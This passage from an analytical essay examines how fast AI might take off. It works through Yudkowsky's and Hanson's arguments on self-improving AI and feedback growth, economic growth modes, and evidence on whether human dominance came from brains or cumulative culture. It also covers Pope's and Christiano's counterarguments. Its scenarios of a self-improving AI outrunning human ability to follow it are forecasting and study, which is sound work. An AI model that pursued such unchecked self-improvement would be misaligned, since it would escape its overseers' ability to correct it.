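Ten years before "Hard Takeoff", Yudkowsky was arguing that feedback leaves little middle ground. In September 1998, on the Extropians mailing list, an early forum for futurists, Hanson asked what Yudkowsky's forecasts of very fast growth rested on, if not an analogy with other growth in intelligence. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, replied that nature contains no self-enhancing intelligence to compare with. He argued that in human evolution one thing optimises another, whereas a self-improving AI optimises itself.

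He predicted that such an AI would advance through "sharp snaps and bottlenecks". Each gain in intelligence lets the AI make its own code more efficient. If the extra efficiency is enough to produce another such gain, the AI has a breakthrough and improves rapidly until it runs out of such improvements. If not, it is stuck at a bottleneck until people improve it or give it more computing power.

In the message that Yudkowsky was answering, Hanson had also pointed out that people have been improving themselves for a long time. By a six-year-old's standard, which counts what someone knows and can do, they are vastly more intelligent than their ancestors of 100,000 years ago. He drew three lessons from this:

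- People make the easy, valuable improvements first, which offsets the advantage of being smarter later.
- The whole economy improves together, and no single creature improves itself alone.
- Easy big wins are rare, so most growth comes from many small improvements.

Yudkowsky thought that the history of AI looked quite different, with a few big wins, such as neural networks, in "a vast wasteland of useless failures". *Re: Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1998) quotes Hanson's reply that half a dozen big insights would fit on one short page. Anyone who understood the page should then be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else, which is plainly false. This is a good argument that a few insights aren't enough, but it doesn't show that they are unnecessary, since one insight can make thousands of small improvements possible.

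By October, Yudkowsky (1998) had another reason, given in *AI big wins*: positive feedback would produce breakthroughs and bottlenecks even without big wins. Hanson called the argument muddled, but the equation above makes it clearer. Every doubling takes the same time only when a is exactly 1. Each doubling takes longer than the last if a is below 1, and less time if a is above 1. In "Hard Takeoff", Yudkowsky describes a gentle takeoff as a keyhole that an AI could pass through only if its returns diminished at exactly the right rate.

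Growth can stay close to ordinary compound interest over a thousandfold increase in ability even if a is not exactly 1, because each doubling takes 2<sup>1−a</sup> times as long as the one before. If a is 0.9, each doubling takes about 7% longer, so after ten doublings, when ability has grown about a thousandfold, the next one takes twice as long as the first did. If a is 1.1, it takes half as long. In both cases, growth neither stalls nor explodes over that range. The claim that it must do one or the other is much more convincing when a is far from 1, or when there is room for improvement by factors of many millions.

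### Fast by whose clock?

Even if a is exactly 1, takeoff could be fast or slow. A commenter on "Hard Takeoff" objects that m can take any value, so the equation doesn't set a boundary between the two. Ability doubles every 69 years if m is 0.01 per year, and every five days if m is 50 per year.

The first nuclear reactor, which Yudkowsky uses as an illustration, shows how much this matters. In Chicago in December 1942, Enrico Fermi's pile of uranium and graphite reached a multiplication factor of 1.0006, so 10,000 neutrons produced an average of 10,006 in the next generation. The number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, and Fermi's team shut the pile down after 28 minutes. The number grew this slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. If the neutrons released immediately had reached a factor of 1.0006 alone, the number would have doubled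 every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast, with the same return on each neutron.

Yudkowsky told commenters he was predicting only that AI would miss the narrow band of speeds that people can follow. He compared this band to livable temperatures. Most of the universe is much hotter or colder than the Earth, and we think of our conditions as normal because we live in them.

One objection is that AI starts inside the band. At first people do all the work of improving it, possibly for many years, and for some time after that it still depends on them to build its parts. Its early speed is therefore not a random draw from all possible speeds. The objection seems right about the beginning of a takeoff, which determines whether anyone gets a warning. It is less reassuring about later stages, when people may no longer be doing any of the work.

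Self-improvement could begin slowly. Suppose it takes 80 years of research to build an AI that does as much research as the whole field, and each year has added one unit to the quality of AI. The new system starts at 80 units and adds one in its first year, which is growth of 1.25%. If a is 1, its quality takes about 55 years to double. But this result depends on quality having risen by the same amount each year. If human researchers had been doubling it every year, an AI that did equally good work would also double it about once a year.

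### What if growth depends on the logarithm of intelligence?

A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy raises a different doubt. Chess programs' ratings rose almost linearly for more than 30 years, although their hardware and algorithms improved exponentially. If designing machines is like playing chess, a machine improves itself at a speed proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, and over a time T its intelligence grows roughly as T log T. A machine whose intelligence rose from a thousand to a million units would improve only twice as fast. Between year 100 and year 1,000, its intelligence would grow about 15-fold, compared with tenfold if growth were linear.

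The argument depends on treating chess ratings as the natural measure of improvement. The same programs improved exponentially when measured by their odds of winning. Applying the comparison to takeoff requires knowing whether a machine's research output grows like the rating or like the odds. The post does not settle this, though its author finds sharply diminishing returns very plausible based on complexity theory. The post does show that Good was wrong to say an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

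The post also makes the mistake of ruling out faster-than-exponential growth on the grounds that growth can't become infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can be faster than exponential and still finite, by treating improvement as a series of steps. An AI has to be built before it can help to design its successor. Suppose that a is 2 and m is 0.1, as in the last row of the table, but that each improvement takes effect only at the end of the year. Ability then grows at an accelerating rate but stays finite in every year, reaching 6.1 after ten years, about 16,000 after 15 and about 26 million after 16.

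Ability could become infinite only if the time for one trip around the loop, which the paper calls the generation time, shrank towards zero quickly enough. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, and then work twice as fast on the new machines, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, so any number of doublings would fit into four years.

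In practice the loop probably has a minimum length. A new way of making chips can take decades to develop, and a better method for the main stage of training an AI model takes months. Some changes to the software around a model take only seconds, but on their own they would probably soon stop helping. According to the paper, growth could therefore plausibly start at the human rate, speed up while AI shortens the loop, settle at a much faster exponential rate and finally level off.

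On this account, Yudkowsky's two outcomes leave out an important possibility, a permanent but limited increase in speed. That could still be dangerous. If AI research went ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate.

### Hanson's growth modes

Human history contains a lot of feedback, because people use tools and knowledge to make better tools and learn more. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, examined how fast this feedback made the world economy grow. He describes the past as a few long periods of exponential growth, or modes, each with its own doubling time.

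| What grew | Doubling time | When the mode began to dominate | Speed compared with the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| World output under foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| World output under farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 250 times |
| World output under industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140 times |

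For the last three modes, Hanson started from a history of world output by the economist Brad De Long, who multiplied population estimates by estimates of income per person. Hanson replaced the oldest figures with newer ones based partly on genetics, which give a population of about 10,000 people two million years ago and about half a million people 750,000 years ago. He then fitted a combination of exponential curves to all 54 data points. His formula lets each transition be sudden or gradual, and in the best fit the change to farming is sudden and the change to industry is gradual.

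The doubling time of about six years for industry is an inference about where this slow change is heading, since output was doubling only about every 15 years when he wrote. A simpler version of the model, which adds the curves together, gives 15 years for industry but needs an extra mode with a doubling time of 58 years, which is hard to explain. World output has not come close to doubling in six years since then, and it took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019.

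If another growth mode arrives and is faster by a similar factor, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson calculates that within six years of such a mode becoming noticeable, the economy would grow by a larger factor than it grew over the previous two million years. So he largely agrees with Yudkowsky that the future could be fast. But he expects the whole economy to speed up at a transition, and he infers this from a pattern in past growth rates, without any theory of minds that redesign themselves.

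His growth modes are evidence against the view that growth must either stall at a bottleneck or run away after a breakthrough. World output doubled about nine times under foraging and nearly eight times under farming, and in his model it neither stalled nor ran away within either period. Yudkowsky replies that people could not use these gains to improve their own brains. Agriculture and science made people richer without giving them more or faster neurons, whereas an AI could use its gains to improve the intelligence that produced them.

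Yudkowsky makes the same point about Moore's law, the trend by which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In 2001 he asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why his graph continued the same trend after computers had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thinks the trend measured how fast human engineers could solve each problem, so faster engineers should make it steeper. This is a good reason not to extend a trend unchanged after the minds behind it have changed, but we can't work out from it how much steeper the trend would become.

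### Was brain growth itself exponential?

Hanson derives the figure of 34 million years from two trends that the palaeontologist Dale Russell reported in 1983. The mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years. Brain size divided by the ⅔ power of body size doubled about every 50 million years. Multiplying the first rate by ⅔ and adding the second gives ⅔ × 1/70 + 1/50, or about 1/34.

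This trend is in the size of the largest brain on Earth at any time, which has never been a human's. An elephant's is about three times as heavy as ours. Hanson warns that brain size isn't directly comparable with world output, and in *Testing My Growth Model* he calls the data on the animal, forager and early farming eras "pretty poor". Roughly exponential growth in the largest brains over 550 million years is therefore weak evidence about how hominins became intelligent.

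The hominin fossils don't fit a single exponential curve. I calculated growth rates from the average brain volumes and the midpoints of the dates given earlier. Brains grew by about 0.08 doublings per million years between *Sahelanthropus* and *Australopithecus afarensis*, about 0.34 between *A. afarensis* and the Dmanisi fossils, and about 0.65 between Dmanisi and *Homo heidelbergensis*. Exponential growth would have kept the rate constant, but it rose about eightfold, and later brains shrank. These rates are rough, because *Sahelanthropus* is known from a single skull and some of the others may not be our ancestors.

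If the acceleration is real, hominin evolution probably contained some feedback. Larger brains may have led to better tools and more to learn, which made even larger brains useful. That loop would have been slow and indirect, because it worked only through births and deaths, and each cycle probably took many generations. An AI that edits its own software can use gains in intelligence to improve its design much more directly, so even a good estimate of the hominin loop's speed would not give the speed of an AI loop.

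### One accelerating curve

Other researchers see a single curve rather than Hanson's separate modes. The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that over the last million years the growth rate of the population was roughly proportional to its size, which means a is 2 in the notation above. The usual explanation is that more people have more ideas, and better ideas make it possible to feed more people.

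David Roodman developed this approach in Open Philanthropy's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). In his model, growth also speeds up as the economy gets larger, but he adds random shocks, so an unlucky century can affect everything that follows. In the central projection, output becomes infinite around the middle of this century. Roodman doesn't treat this as a literal forecast. He concludes that any system whose growth rate rises with its size is "inherently unstable".

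Hanson also tried fitting a simple accelerating curve. The best fit had an average error of 10%, compared with 1.7% for his modes, and predicted infinite output in 2004. However, we should expect his formula to fit better, because it has eight adjustable numbers and a basic accelerating curve has about three. The growth of recent decades is a problem for both models. Under Roodman's curve, growth should have kept speeding up, and under Hanson's industrial mode, the doubling time should have been approaching six years.

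One possible reason is that the loop through population has weakened. People in richer countries now have fewer children, so more output no longer leads to more researchers the way it once did. AI could restore the loop, because a company can spend its profits on running more copies of a program.

The data may be too poor to choose between the two accounts. If the estimate of world output for AD 1 is wrong by a factor of two, correcting it would change the calculated growth rate over the next thousand years by 0.07 percentage points a year. Hanson's rate for the entire farming era is 0.076% a year, so the error would be almost as large as the rate itself. The foraging mode is even less certain because it depends on a handful of population estimates spread over two million years. In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, an essay about these growth claims, Roodman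 himself writes that "the data are so bad" that elaborate mathematics may add little to an informal debate.

The broad acceleration in economic growth is much better established than the shape of the curve. World output took roughly a thousand years to double under farming and now takes about 20. Human brains got slightly smaller during that time, so any feedback that drove this growth must have worked mainly through population and knowledge.

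## Was the jump made by brains or by culture?

Since the invention of farming, people have become more capable mainly because each generation inherited more knowledge. Researchers call this process cumulative culture. Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich, who study how culture evolves, think it also explains how humans first became more capable than the other apes. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compares it to a ratchet, because people copy an improved tool and then improve it further.

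Human culture accumulates, so people can build things that nobody could invent alone, such as satellites. Chimpanzees have culture too, but it doesn't seem to accumulate. Field researchers have listed 39 local traditions, including ways of using tools and grooming. Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, point out that one clever chimpanzee might have invented even the most complicated of these alone.

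Henrich illustrates the point with lost explorers. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills starved in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people had lived for thousands of years. Ordinary human brains and a strong reason to use them did not save the explorers. They ate plenty of flour made from a fern called nardoo, but they probably skipped the steps that make it safe to live on.

On the rival view, individual reasoning improved greatly, and culture took off because there was finally something worth passing on. In a dialogue Yudkowsky wrote between the two views, one speaker imagines chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly from brain to brain, and says they would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. There is a little real evidence about how much chimpanzees can learn from others. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took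 a young chimpanzee, Gua, into their home and raised her alongside their infant son. She learned to obey spoken requests and eat with a spoon, but she never learned to talk. Later chimpanzees learned more than a hundred signs from their trainers but never got much further.

So people without the right culture can starve where food is available, and chimpanzees gain very little from being surrounded by human culture. If achievement depends on brains multiplied by culture, there is no correct way to divide the credit between them. Researchers can still ask the narrower question of whether young humans reason better than apes before anyone has taught them much.

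### Toddlers against apes

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Ten tests involved physical problems, such as tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities or choosing a tool that would work, and six involved social ones, such as copying a solution, following someone's gaze or using a pointing finger to find food. The children should have done better on both kinds of test if humans simply have more general intelligence, but only on the social tests if the human advantage starts with a talent for learning from others.

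The children were far ahead only on the social tests, where they got about 74% of the trials right and the two ape species got between 33% and 36%. On the physical tests, the children and the chimpanzees each scored about 68%, and the orangutans about 59%. Despite their similar physical averages, chimpanzees were better than children at adding quantities and at using a stick to reach a reward, and children were better at causal puzzles that they had to think through before acting.

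The difference in age complicates the comparison. The chimpanzees in the study averaged ten years old, close to adulthood, and the children had already matched them at two and a half. The children would soon overtake them, but the tests can't show whether that would happen because adults teach children or because children's brains are still growing, which is most of what the two camps disagree about.

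Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, object to this whole kind of comparison. They examined nine well-known studies, including this one, and found that the apes and children differed in much more than species. The apes lived in institutions and took the tests in cages, while the children came from families and had spent their lives among people who point at things. In an earlier study of pointing, the apes did worse than the children on average, but two apes that had grown up in human surroundings did about as well as the children. In another study, researchers put food six metres away from apes but toys less than two metres away from infants, and concluded that only humans gesture from a distance. When Leavens and others tested 166 chimpanzees at distances like the infants', about half gestured without coming closer, as the infants had.

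These criticisms weaken the social result more than the physical one. Living in a cage should make it harder to judge quantities as well as to read gestures, yet the chimpanzees kept up on the physical tests. Years of practice with pointing would help only on the social tests. Poor early care is a less likely explanation. *Psychological Health of Orphan Bonobos and Chimpanzees in African Sanctuaries* compared 14 orphaned apes with 14 raised by their mothers and found no difference in their social scores. But apes raised by their mothers haven't been taught human pointing either, so this comparison doesn't rule out lack of practice. *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars*, published in 2026, warns against treating the results of traumatised or deprived apes as the upper limit of what apes can do.

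The physical result has a different problem, which is that monkeys and ravens did about as well as apes on the tests. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) covers 18 macaques and baboons, and *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* covers ravens, whose brains weigh about 15 grams. Either brain size makes little difference to physical reasoning across all these species, or the tests are too easy or too crude to measure the difference. If the tests can't distinguish a macaque from a chimpanzee, a tie between chimpanzees and toddlers is weak evidence of how well either can reason.

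Social skill may itself be tied to brain size. In *Reading wild minds*, seven primate species played simple competitive games against people, and researchers inferred from each animal's choices how far it anticipated its opponent. Species with larger brains were better at this, but species that live in larger groups were not. Culture may also improve individual reasoning over many generations. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared zoo orangutans of the Sumatran species, which is sociable in the wild, with those of the more solitary Bornean species. The Sumatrans were better at solving problems, as one would expect if animals with more chances to learn from each other evolve brains that are better at learning in general.

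### Why copying has to be accurate

The cultural explanation matters for takeoff because a small change in how well animals copy one another can greatly change how much knowledge they keep. Suppose a skill passes from one person to the next, and each handover succeeds with probability f. On average, the first failure comes at handover number 1/(1 − f). That is the tenth handover if f is 90%, the twentieth if it is 95%, and the hundredth if it is 99%. Going from 90% to 95% therefore doubles the expected length of the chain, which doubles the time in which somebody might improve the skill.

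Most skills have more than one learner. If each person who knows a skill has n learners, and each learner acquires it with probability f, the number of people who know it is multiplied by about nf in each generation, at least while the skill is rare. The skill dies out if nf is below 1 and can last indefinitely if nf is above 1. With two learners per person, the boundary is at f = 50%, and a species could cross it by becoming slightly better at copying, with no great change in its brain.

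Lewis and Laland tested what happens when skills can also be combined and improved. Their simulated group starts with two of ten possible simple skills. In each of 5,000 events, the group invents another simple skill, combines two skills, modifies one, or loses one. Less useful skills are more likely to be lost, and the rate of loss represents how inaccurately skills are copied.

Culture accumulated only when losses made up at most half of the events, and it became much richer when losses fell from 50% to 40%. Across all the runs, the rate of loss accounted for 75% of the variation in how rich the culture became. Considered separately, the rate of combining skills accounted for 30%, and the rate of inventing new ones accounted for almost none. Lewis and Laland take this as support for Tomasello and as evidence against the idea of the heroic inventor.

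The threshold at one half is unsurprising, because every event either adds a skill or removes one, so the total can grow steadily only if additions are more common than losses. The better evidence is that loss remained the most important factor in a second set of simulations, where the four rates varied independently. A more basic weakness, which Lewis and Laland acknowledge, is that no one had measured how accurately any species copies. The simulations therefore show how a modest improvement in copying could have set off cumulative culture, but not that it did.

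Muthukrishna and colleagues also found a high threshold for copying accuracy in their simulations of brains and learning. Cumulative culture appeared under a wide range of conditions when copying was more than 85% accurate, provided that the population already consisted of social learners. If the population began with animals that mostly learned alone, copying had to be almost perfect.

Laboratory experiments with people give mixed support. Each participant improves an object, such as a paper aeroplane or a basket, and passes it on to the next. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of such work, reports that results improve more reliably in larger groups and when participants can teach or talk. It also describes cases where a technology got better although nobody understood why it worked, which suggests that cumulative culture needs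 less individual reasoning than expected. But Saldana, Fagot and colleagues, in *High-fidelity copying is not necessarily the key to cumulative cultural evolution*, note that experiments with both monkeys and people have cast doubt on whether cumulative culture requires accurate copying.

### The Tasmanian case

If knowledge depends on copying, people should sometimes lose it. In 2004 Henrich argued that this happened in Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Over the following millennia its inhabitants, perhaps 4,000 people, stopped making bone tools and stopped eating fish. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had one of the simplest toolkits ever recorded, much simpler than the mainland's.

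In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the population. The typical copy is worse than the original by an amount α, but results vary, with a spread β, and occasionally somebody does better than the master. The more people try, the more likely this is. With N people, average skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

If α is nine times β, the population needs about 4,550 people to keep the skill at its present level. An island of 4,000 people would slowly get worse at it, even if they were no less intelligent than their ancestors.

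However, the critical population depends exponentially on the ratio α/β, which nobody has measured. If α is seven times β, about 620 people are enough, and Tasmania's population should have been large enough. Critics such as the anthropologist Dwight Read also think the Tasmanians may have lost little they needed. Hunter-gatherers tend to have elaborate tools in harsh, risky places and simpler ones in milder places, whatever their population size. Giving up fish could have been sensible where seals and wallabies provided more fat.

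Comparisons between other societies haven't settled whether larger populations develop more complicated technology. Michelle Kline and Boyd reported in 2010 that among ten island societies in Oceania, larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools and more complicated ones. Krist Vaesen and three colleagues argued in 2016 that neither the models nor the archaeological evidence shows that population size drives technology in general. The answer also depends on what counts as complicated. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* measures complexity by how strongly the steps in making a tool depend on one another, instead of simply by the number of parts or steps.

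Tasmania is therefore an uncertain example of a population losing knowledge because it was too small. If Henrich is right about it, people with the same brains can have very different levels of technology depending on how many other people they are in contact with.

### Dating the jump

Stone tools are the best record of when culture began to accumulate. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, counted the steps needed to make these tools. ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology traced back* reports that the sample covered 62 ways of making tools, from 57 sites. To estimate what hominins could make without cumulative culture, Paige and Perreault used tools made by living apes, stones that experimenters had struck at random, and attempts by untrained people. These took one to six steps.

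Until about 1.8 million years ago, hominin tools took two to four steps to make. From then until about 600,000 years ago they took four to seven, hardly more than an untrained person manages. The number then rose quickly, to as many as 18, according to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024). Scientific American cites a 10,000-year-old blade from Finland that took 19. Paige and Perreault conclude that hominins had begun to rely on cumulative culture by about 600,000 years ago, possibly before the ancestors of Neanderthals and modern humans separated.

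The untrained people had modern brains and still didn't get past six steps, so a large brain isn't enough to make the later tools. But they had only a short time to practise, whereas an ancient toolmaker had a lifetime.

By 600,000 years ago some hominins had brains about three times as large as a chimpanzee's. Better tools and larger brains therefore appeared at roughly the same time, so the date itself doesn't favor culture over brains. Also, not everyone accepts that technology generally tends to become more complex. *Complexity and technological evolution* finds that two studies often cited as evidence of this tendency don't support it. One of them counted outstanding contributions to science, which shows that the number of contributions grew over time, but not that they became more complex.

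Other finds fit a date in the same broad period. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* places the first evidence of cumulative culture between 750,000 and 125,000 years ago, when people began fixing stone points to wooden shafts with adhesive, a technique that is very hard to learn just by watching. A 2025 study of handaxes from Jaljulia in Israel, *Late Acheulian stone-working by the riverbank*, interprets some as products of cumulative culture. The makers had shaped these handaxes so that further flakes could be struck from them in a planned way.

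The much longer period before that is hard to explain if accurate copying is sufficient. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, examined the dates of early toolmaking sites in Africa and found no gap long enough to suggest that hominins ever forgot how to make stone tools. Yet hominins improved the skill very little in more than a million years. They may have kept reinventing it, since the tools were simple enough for an untrained individual to work out. Or they may have copied well but seldom thought of a worthwhile change, which would give individual reasoning a larger role.

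The later part of the record looks quite different:

| Years ago | What appears |
|---|---|
| about 300,000 | *Homo sapiens*, in Africa; wooden spears, hearths and dwellings, made by several kinds of hominin |
| 90,000–65,000 | Abstract art, barbed bone points and shell ornaments in Africa |
| after about 60,000 | Lasting settlement outside Africa, eventually on every continent except Antarctica |
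| 45,000–35,000 | Standardised sets of tools, needles, elaborate shelters and ritual burials |
| about 12,000 | Farming |
| about 5,000 | Writing |

Brains had reached modern size by the date in the top row of this table, more than 200,000 years before people spread around the world. The archaeologist Richard Klein has long argued that a genetic change about 50,000 years ago reorganised the brain and made modern behaviour possible, perhaps by improving language. Such a change could have left no trace in fossil skulls. In "The revolution that wasn't" (2000), Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks replied that the supposedly new behaviours had appeared in Africa one at a time over more than 200,000 years. They argued that the change looked sudden because archaeologists knew Europe best, and modern humans arrived there late with most of their skills already in place.

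Genetic evidence also makes a late mutation less likely. Some groups in southern Africa began to separate from other human populations well over 100,000 years ago. Their descendants learn the same languages and mathematics as anyone else raised among people who teach them. The common ancestors of these groups and everyone else therefore probably had the necessary brains already, unless the mutation somehow spread to everybody much later.

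The record contains at least two accelerations. The first, around 600,000 years ago, came while brains were growing, so either brains or culture could explain it. The second, within the last 100,000 years, had much larger effects but came with little or no sign of a change in brains. Nearly everything that makes the human advantage look overwhelming, from settling the Arctic to landing on the Moon, dates from the second. Humans 300,000 years ago were dangerous and had good spears, but their advantage over other apes was much less obvious.

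### The hardware of a whole species

If culture produced most of the jump, it was a mistake to compare one human brain with one chimpanzee brain. The Moon landing depended on the combined knowledge of billions of people. There are between 170,000 and 300,000 wild chimpanzees and more than eight billion humans, each with about three times as many neurons. By that count, humanity has roughly 100,000 times as much hardware as chimpanzees do, which is about 17 doublings, compared with fewer than two between individual brains.

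But most of that hardware came after the jump. By the estimates Hanson used for his growth modes, there were only about half a million people 750,000 years ago, hardly more than the number of chimpanzees now. The early stages needed little hardware, and the later stages used a great deal because culture had made it possible to feed more people.

In the 2008 debate, Hanson argued that sharing knowledge was the decisive change, and that humans pulled ahead because one person's discovery could spread to everyone else and stay in use. He likewise expected many AI projects to gain more from one another's discoveries than any could gain alone. If so, takeoff might be very fast for the world as a whole even if no single system improved suddenly.

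That conclusion also depends on AI systems sharing their discoveries with outsiders. A company that runs a million copies of one program can let them share everything with each other while keeping it from competitors. Early humans similarly shared discoveries with each other but not with chimpanzees.

### Can a gain like this happen twice?

Another objection to the comparison with AI is that the jump was a gain that can only happen once. On this view, knowledge either accumulates or it doesn't, and humans have already crossed that threshold. AI inherits the results, but a smarter machine can't cross the threshold again. Yudkowsky develops this objection and then argues against it in the "One-Time Gains" section of his 2013 report.

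His first answer is that humans may be only "1% over the threshold", with most of the benefit still to come. People pass on knowledge slowly and lose most of it. They can't copy a complete skill from one head to another, let alone make a thousand copies of Einstein who know each other's thoughts.

He then offers a reply for the other side. Suppose that what counts is the most thinking anyone manages to accumulate. If a hundred million people share nothing, each accumulates only one person's worth, while a thousand people who pool 1% of their work accumulate ten people's worth. But if the hundred million also pool 1%, they accumulate a million people's worth, and a thousand people who share everything accumulate only a thousand. On these assumptions, the first 1% of sharing matters a great deal, and a small group gains much less from the other 99%.

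The example depends on the small group staying small. An AI that shares perfectly and can also make a hundred million copies of itself would accumulate a hundred times as much as the people do. Yudkowsky also asks why larger gains followed the printing press than followed speech or writing, if the only important threshold lay far in the past.

A second version of the objection concerns what a mind can understand. A chimpanzee can't grasp the number thirty-seven, but perhaps a mind that can grasp numbers, symbols and abstract rules can in principle grasp anything, so there is no higher level to reach. The argument borrows from computer science, where any general-purpose computer can run any program, given enough time and memory. Yudkowsky finds this version much weaker. Someone who can't follow linear algebra could, with endless patience and paper, simulate by hand a mathematician who can,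 without coming to understand linear algebra themselves.

He concludes that humans probably crossed some thresholds, but that a species as young as ours is unlikely to have crossed all the important ones. People can't expand onto new hardware, rewrite their own algorithms or carry out very long chains of reasoning without mistakes. He concedes that records of past growth can hardly confirm or refute claims about one-time gains. He seems right that further important thresholds probably remain, but that is no reason to think AI will cross one quickly, and developers may cross some of them gradually.

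### Has AI already had its cultural revolution?

Pope makes the most specific case that AI can't repeat the human jump. He argues that in most animals, everything a generation learns is lost when it dies, and only genetic changes carry over. Learning within a lifetime is very fast, and humans began to pass on its results by teaching their children.

He gives a rough estimate of the difference. If a brain updates itself twice a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time natural selection makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn becomes part of lasting culture, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes. The calculation treats one update in a brain as worth one generation of selection, which is little more than a guess. But if the result were 100 times too high, culture would still advance about 1,000 times as fast.

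Pope thinks AI developers have no such waste to eliminate. They spend most of their resources training one large model that keeps what it learns, rather than running a slow outer search over millions of AIs that each learn for a lifetime and then vanish. Researchers have tried methods with an inner and an outer learning process, including one that used 10 to 40 times as much computing in the inner process as in the outer. Later work got about the same results with almost no inner computing.

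Developers usually start each new model from scratch, which looks like the same mistake, but Pope argues that this wastes little because each leading model uses several times as much computing as the one before. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier ones together would have used only about 11% as much as the newest. Reusing that work would help, but by far less than a factor of 100,000.

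He mocks people who still reason from evolution by comparing them to engineers who worry that their cars will explode because another company's did, when that company was run by "insane space clowns" who fitted landmines as hubcaps. Once we know that landmines caused those explosions and that our own cars have none, the explosions are no evidence that ours will explode.

That reasoning is valid if culture explains the whole jump, and the evidence for that is mixed. Pope says the abilities of individual brains rose smoothly but mattered little until culture could use them. Brain size may have risen smoothly, but no one has a measure of how well extinct hominins could reason. If part of the jump came from a brain change that let people think in new ways, Pope's explanation covers only the rest, and AI could still make a jump similar to the part caused by that change.

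Pope's argument can also be answered on its own terms, because AI does discard a great deal of learning, though in a different place. A language model that works on a problem for an hour may discover which approaches fail, how an unfamiliar program behaves and what its user really wants. Unless someone saves these lessons, they are lost when the session ends, and a million copies of the model may each have to learn them again. This resembles the generation of apes that dies without teaching its young. A method that lets all the copies keep and combine such lessons would give AI something close to a culture of its own.

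The gain from pooling would depend on how much useful learning is lost now. For hundreds of millions of years before human culture, a lifetime of learning was lost whenever an animal died. AI models are already trained on a large share of what humans have written, which probably includes the easiest lessons. Many of the remaining lessons concern a single user or piece of software, and copies working on similar problems will learn many of the same things. Pooling alone therefore seems unlikely to produce a gain as large as the one from human culture. A much smaller gain could still arrive suddenly, because a program can receive a new skill as a file, while every child has to learn to read from the beginning.

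Pope doesn't rule out a fast takeoff. He thinks one could happen if AI systems did a growing share of AI research, or if they collected new training data for themselves, for example by running biological experiments much faster than people do. He expects both to be less abrupt than the human jump, since neither would release a learning process thousands of times faster than anything before it. AI systems doing AI research has no counterpart in human evolution. Collecting new data looks more like culture, but Pope expects it to be limited by how quickly the world supplies that data. Experiments on living cells, for example, have to wait for the cells to grow.

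## Would the jump have been gradual if evolution had selected for intelligence?

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano expects an AI slightly worse than the full version to matter almost as much, so he has to explain why chimpanzees have had far less effect on the world than humans. His explanation works whether the difference came from brains or culture.

His answer, which *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes, is that natural selection was favouring things other than intelligence in chimpanzees. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares this to a company that designs brilliant products but has no sales department. When the boss opens one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight, because the products were already good. A company that cared about profit would have opened one much sooner.

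Christiano gives two reasons why a valuable ability could stay undeveloped. Natural selection can't look ahead, so it doesn't favor a skill that will matter only to an animal's distant descendants. It also works mostly through individuals, who gain little from passing on what they know, even if their group gains a great deal. When an animal's way of life changes, a skill that used to make no difference can start to affect how many children it has, and selection then improves that skill quickly. As steps, the argument is:

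1. Natural selection did not primarily favor technology, science or cumulative culture in chimpanzees.
2. Simple changes that would have greatly improved these abilities therefore went unused.
3. Once such abilities affected how many children hominins had, selection made those changes quickly.
4. AI developers favor useful abilities all the time.
5. They will therefore find each simple, powerful change early, before it can cause a large jump.

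Step 1 is mostly right. Christiano allows for some overlap between what chimpanzees need and what humans are good at, since otherwise humans would never have evolved. But humans probably outperform chimpanzees by much less on tasks that matter to chimpanzees, such as finding food and dealing with rivals, than they do in engineering.

He concedes that the reply is weaker when the comparison is between John von Neumann and an average person with a brain of about the same size. Selection came closer to favouring technical ability in humans than in chimpanzees, so a large difference between two people is harder to dismiss as a by-product.

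### How much could the human jump prove?

Christiano also argues that the probability of his explanation limits how much evidence the human jump can provide for leaps in intelligence. Suppose that intelligence improves smoothly whenever someone tries to improve it, and let p be the probability that evolution would still have produced a sudden jump because it was selecting for something else. The jump is at most 1/p times as likely in a world where intelligence improves in leaps as in this smooth world. By Bayes' rule, seeing the jump can multiply the odds of the world with leaps by at most 1/p.

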